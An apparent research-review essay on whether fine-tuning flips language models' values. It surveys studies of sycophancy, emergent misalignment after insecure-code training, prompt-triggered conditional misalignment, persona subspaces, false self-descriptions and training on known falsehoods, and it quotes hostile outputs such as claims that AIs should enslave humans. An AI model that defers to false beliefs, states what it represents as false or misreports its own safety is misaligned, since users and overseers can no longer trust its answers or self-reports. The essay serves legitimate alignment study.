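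Other measurements show much smaller losses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions, with and without reasoning. Users' wrong beliefs lowered accuracy in five of the six settings, by at most 5.2 points. Many of the lost right answers became "uncertain", which fails the user but doesn't endorse the user's mistake. DeepSeek without reasoning changed about 12% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18% to "uncertain".

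Further training can make a model more deferential without changing the direction of any value. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, models trained to sound warmer had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated false beliefs. The gap was 6.8 points on plain questions, so deference explains only part of the 11-point gap. Africa and Mani tried seven ways of training their sycophantic models to answer more consistently, and each made sycophancy worse more often than better.

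### Hostile answers after narrow training

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes the best-known example of training that changes a model's values. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first reported the experiment in 2025, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, as expected. It also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

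On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate depended heavily on the questions, falling to 6% on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. On the selected questions, it was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour emergent misalignment.

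Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. Since the insecure code was unchanged, they suggest that the apparent intention behind it made the difference. Someone who secretly gives a customer dangerous code is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies it for a lesson.

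Later experiments make this control less clear-cut. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The educational framing did not reduce misalignment in this model, although both rates were low.

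The original result is a serious failure but not an inversion. Four out of five answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. The models also usually refused openly harmful requests, which a model with inverted values would presumably accept. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

The rate of misaligned answers to open questions can't show a reversal by itself, because there is no rate expected by chance to compare it with. A better test would offer the model pairs of actions, one good and one bad, in random order. A model with no preference would choose the bad action half the time, while a model with inverted values would choose it reliably more often than that, across many kinds of situation.

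### Good and bad behaviour in the same model

Developers rarely train a model on harmful examples alone. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that narrow training is an unrealistic substitute for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested the effects of mixing in harmless data, training on good data after the bad data, and adding instructions to the bad examples that made the behaviour seem acceptable.

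All three precautions greatly reduced misalignment on standard questions, but the models could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on prompts that looked like coding tasks. On the standard versions of the same questions, the rates were below 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively.

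The weights are the same in both tests, so a change in prompts alone can make a well-behaved model harmful. An average over all prompts would hide this change. If 1% of prompts resembled the bad training data, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of those and to none of the others, the overall rate would be only 0.22%.

The educational control also had a conditional effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question had a similar educational framing. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. The prompt's form may matter more than its meaning, because some instructions that meant the opposite of those used in training also brought out the bad behaviour.

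A language model can take on a new identity without its values changing completely. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction meant to contain the effect. When a test prompt repeated that instruction, the models gave Hitler's name as their own nearly 100% of the time, but only 13% of their answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 6% without the instruction.

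Training the model afterwards on helpful and honest conversation worked better than the other precautions. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate of misalignment on the coding-style prompts was down to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate on standard questions, but very low.

### Why a random change should not invert many values

A mathematical argument suggests that real inversions should be rare. Suppose a model's values are a vector of *n* independent weights for honesty, fairness, the user's safety and so on. If training replaced it with a vector in a random direction, the cosine between the two (−1 for exact opposites) would average 0, with a typical size of 1/√*n*. In the table, new values count as largely opposed to the old ones if the cosine is below −0.5.

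| Independent values | Typical size of the cosine | Chance that the new values are largely opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 1 in 20 million |

Further training also starts from the old values and adds a change to them. If the change is perpendicular to the old values and equally large, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with them. If the change is ten times as large, the cosine similarity is 0.10. The model has then lost nearly all the values its developers gave it, and is indifferent to their aims rather than opposed to them.

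The argument holds only if values have many independent parts. The If Anyone Builds It page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* says that human value is complicated, and that many things that usually accompany real goodness sometimes diverge from it. It calls the correlation between good behaviours in today's language models a good sign, but doubts that the "goodness" direction inside them represents real goodness.

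Even if the argument is right, unrelated values aren't necessarily safe, because a model indifferent to people can still harm them when its aims conflict with theirs.

### Why a small change might be enough

The argument also assumes that training changes values in a random direction. A language model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, and in that text, someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably careless about money too. It would be efficient for a model to represent such traits together, on a few shared axes of character. If there were only one axis, with a careful adviser at +1 and a reckless one at −1, training on bad code could move the model along it and change its answers about medicine, money and history at once.

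Several models seem to share such an axis. In seminar slides, Soligo (2025) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The misalignment directions extracted from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other, and removing the same direction made models trained on different datasets behave well again.

Nadaf looked for the axes before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that accounted for most of the difference, out of 5,120 dimensions.

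These four-dimensional "persona subspaces" overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The model therefore used much the same few directions for recklessness in all four subjects.

Nadaf then tested whether misalignment depended on them. After ordinary training on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful training. The rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the size of the addition, up to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers were still coherent. Adding a random direction had no effect.

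This result is good evidence against the assumption of random change, at least for bad advice in this model. The change followed a few directions that already existed, so the top rows of the table are more relevant than the bottom one. The result is weaker evidence that the model can keep its abilities while its values flip. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the subspace may be needed to portray any bad character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

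Steering a model away from the persona direction during training doesn't reliably reduce misalignment either. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this steering raised misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Damage and disagreement within the model

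Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that models' answers became much less steady after training on insecure code. If the training had simply flipped a character axis, the answers should have moved to the other side but stayed as steady as before. Four models each played 100 characters and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. After the training, the share of GPT-4o's ratings at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%. Its ratings also became less repeatable. The highest and lowest of its ten ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement, up from none before training.

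The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so the damage seems to affect their ability to play distinct characters. Training on secure code did some of the same damage, raising GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. Across the four models, a measure of repeatability fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning in general. The test concerns characters the models were asked to play, so it provides only indirect evidence about how they behave as assistants.

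If a model's values lay on a single axis, a harmful model should also describe itself as harmful. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) checked this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by training a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of harmful data. They then gave it descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled. In the columns for harmful answers, a question counts if any of ten answers was harmful, so the figures are higher than they would be with one answer per question.

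| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Models trained on security or legal data behaved about as badly as those trained on medical advice, but always described themselves as well behaved. In early measurements of the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles, which fits this result. So at least two axes are involved, and training can change one without flipping the other.

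The model trained on insecure code did reverse on one task. Weckauff and colleagues showed it one of its own answers beside an artificial alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. It chose correctly 97% of the time when its own answer was harmless but only 14% of the time when it was harmful, well below the 50% expected from guessing. One likely explanation is that it still followed the rule "the harmless answer is mine", which had been reliable before the harmful training. If so, its description of itself did not change when its behaviour did, and asking such a model whether it is safe would be an unreliable test.

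### Saying what the model does not believe

A language model can become misaligned without being trained on harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. After training on slightly wrong mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was over 60% when the mathematics was most obviously wrong, and the model had lost little of its general ability.

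The model had learned to state falsehoods while still representing them as false, so the training had not inverted its idea of truth. When the researchers offered the true and false answers as options, the model still gave the true ones higher probability.

They also tested this explanation by teaching the model one false fact at a time, using 12 facts. After training, they used a truth probe to measure how strongly the model still favoured the true version. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned its other answers were, with a correlation of 0.96 after they excluded one fact, about Pluto, that didn't fit. With so few facts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.99. Truth probes can change sign in a new context, so the multiple-choice results are a useful second measure.

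Misalignment also depended on how the training data presented the false fact. One version of the data came from a model told to assert the fact and never admit that it was false, while another described a coherent world where the fact was true. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and usually left the model believing the falsehood. Inverting a belief therefore harmed the model's general behaviour less than teaching the model to contradict a belief it kept. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, so a developer could not rely on such a filter to find the problem.

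### Stories about well-behaved and misaligned AI

Tests with pairs of actions come closest to measuring an inversion directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on ordinary web text. For some models, about 1% of the text was artificial documents about AI systems that behaved well in difficult situations, or about systems that behaved badly. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action, presenting each pair in both orders.

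The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered this to 9%, while documents about misaligned AI raised it only to 51%. That model had a weak preference for good actions, and about five billion tokens of bad examples removed the preference without creating the opposite one. On questions about situations the documents had not covered, the rate was 40% with or without the bad examples, while the good examples lowered it to 6%.

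The models then went through the same further training to become assistants. After it, the one trained on text about misaligned AI chose bad actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The models were small and chose between written options, and fine-tuning on some harmful datasets has much stronger effects. But the experiment shows that training a model on even a large amount of text about bad behaviour need not make it prefer that behaviour.
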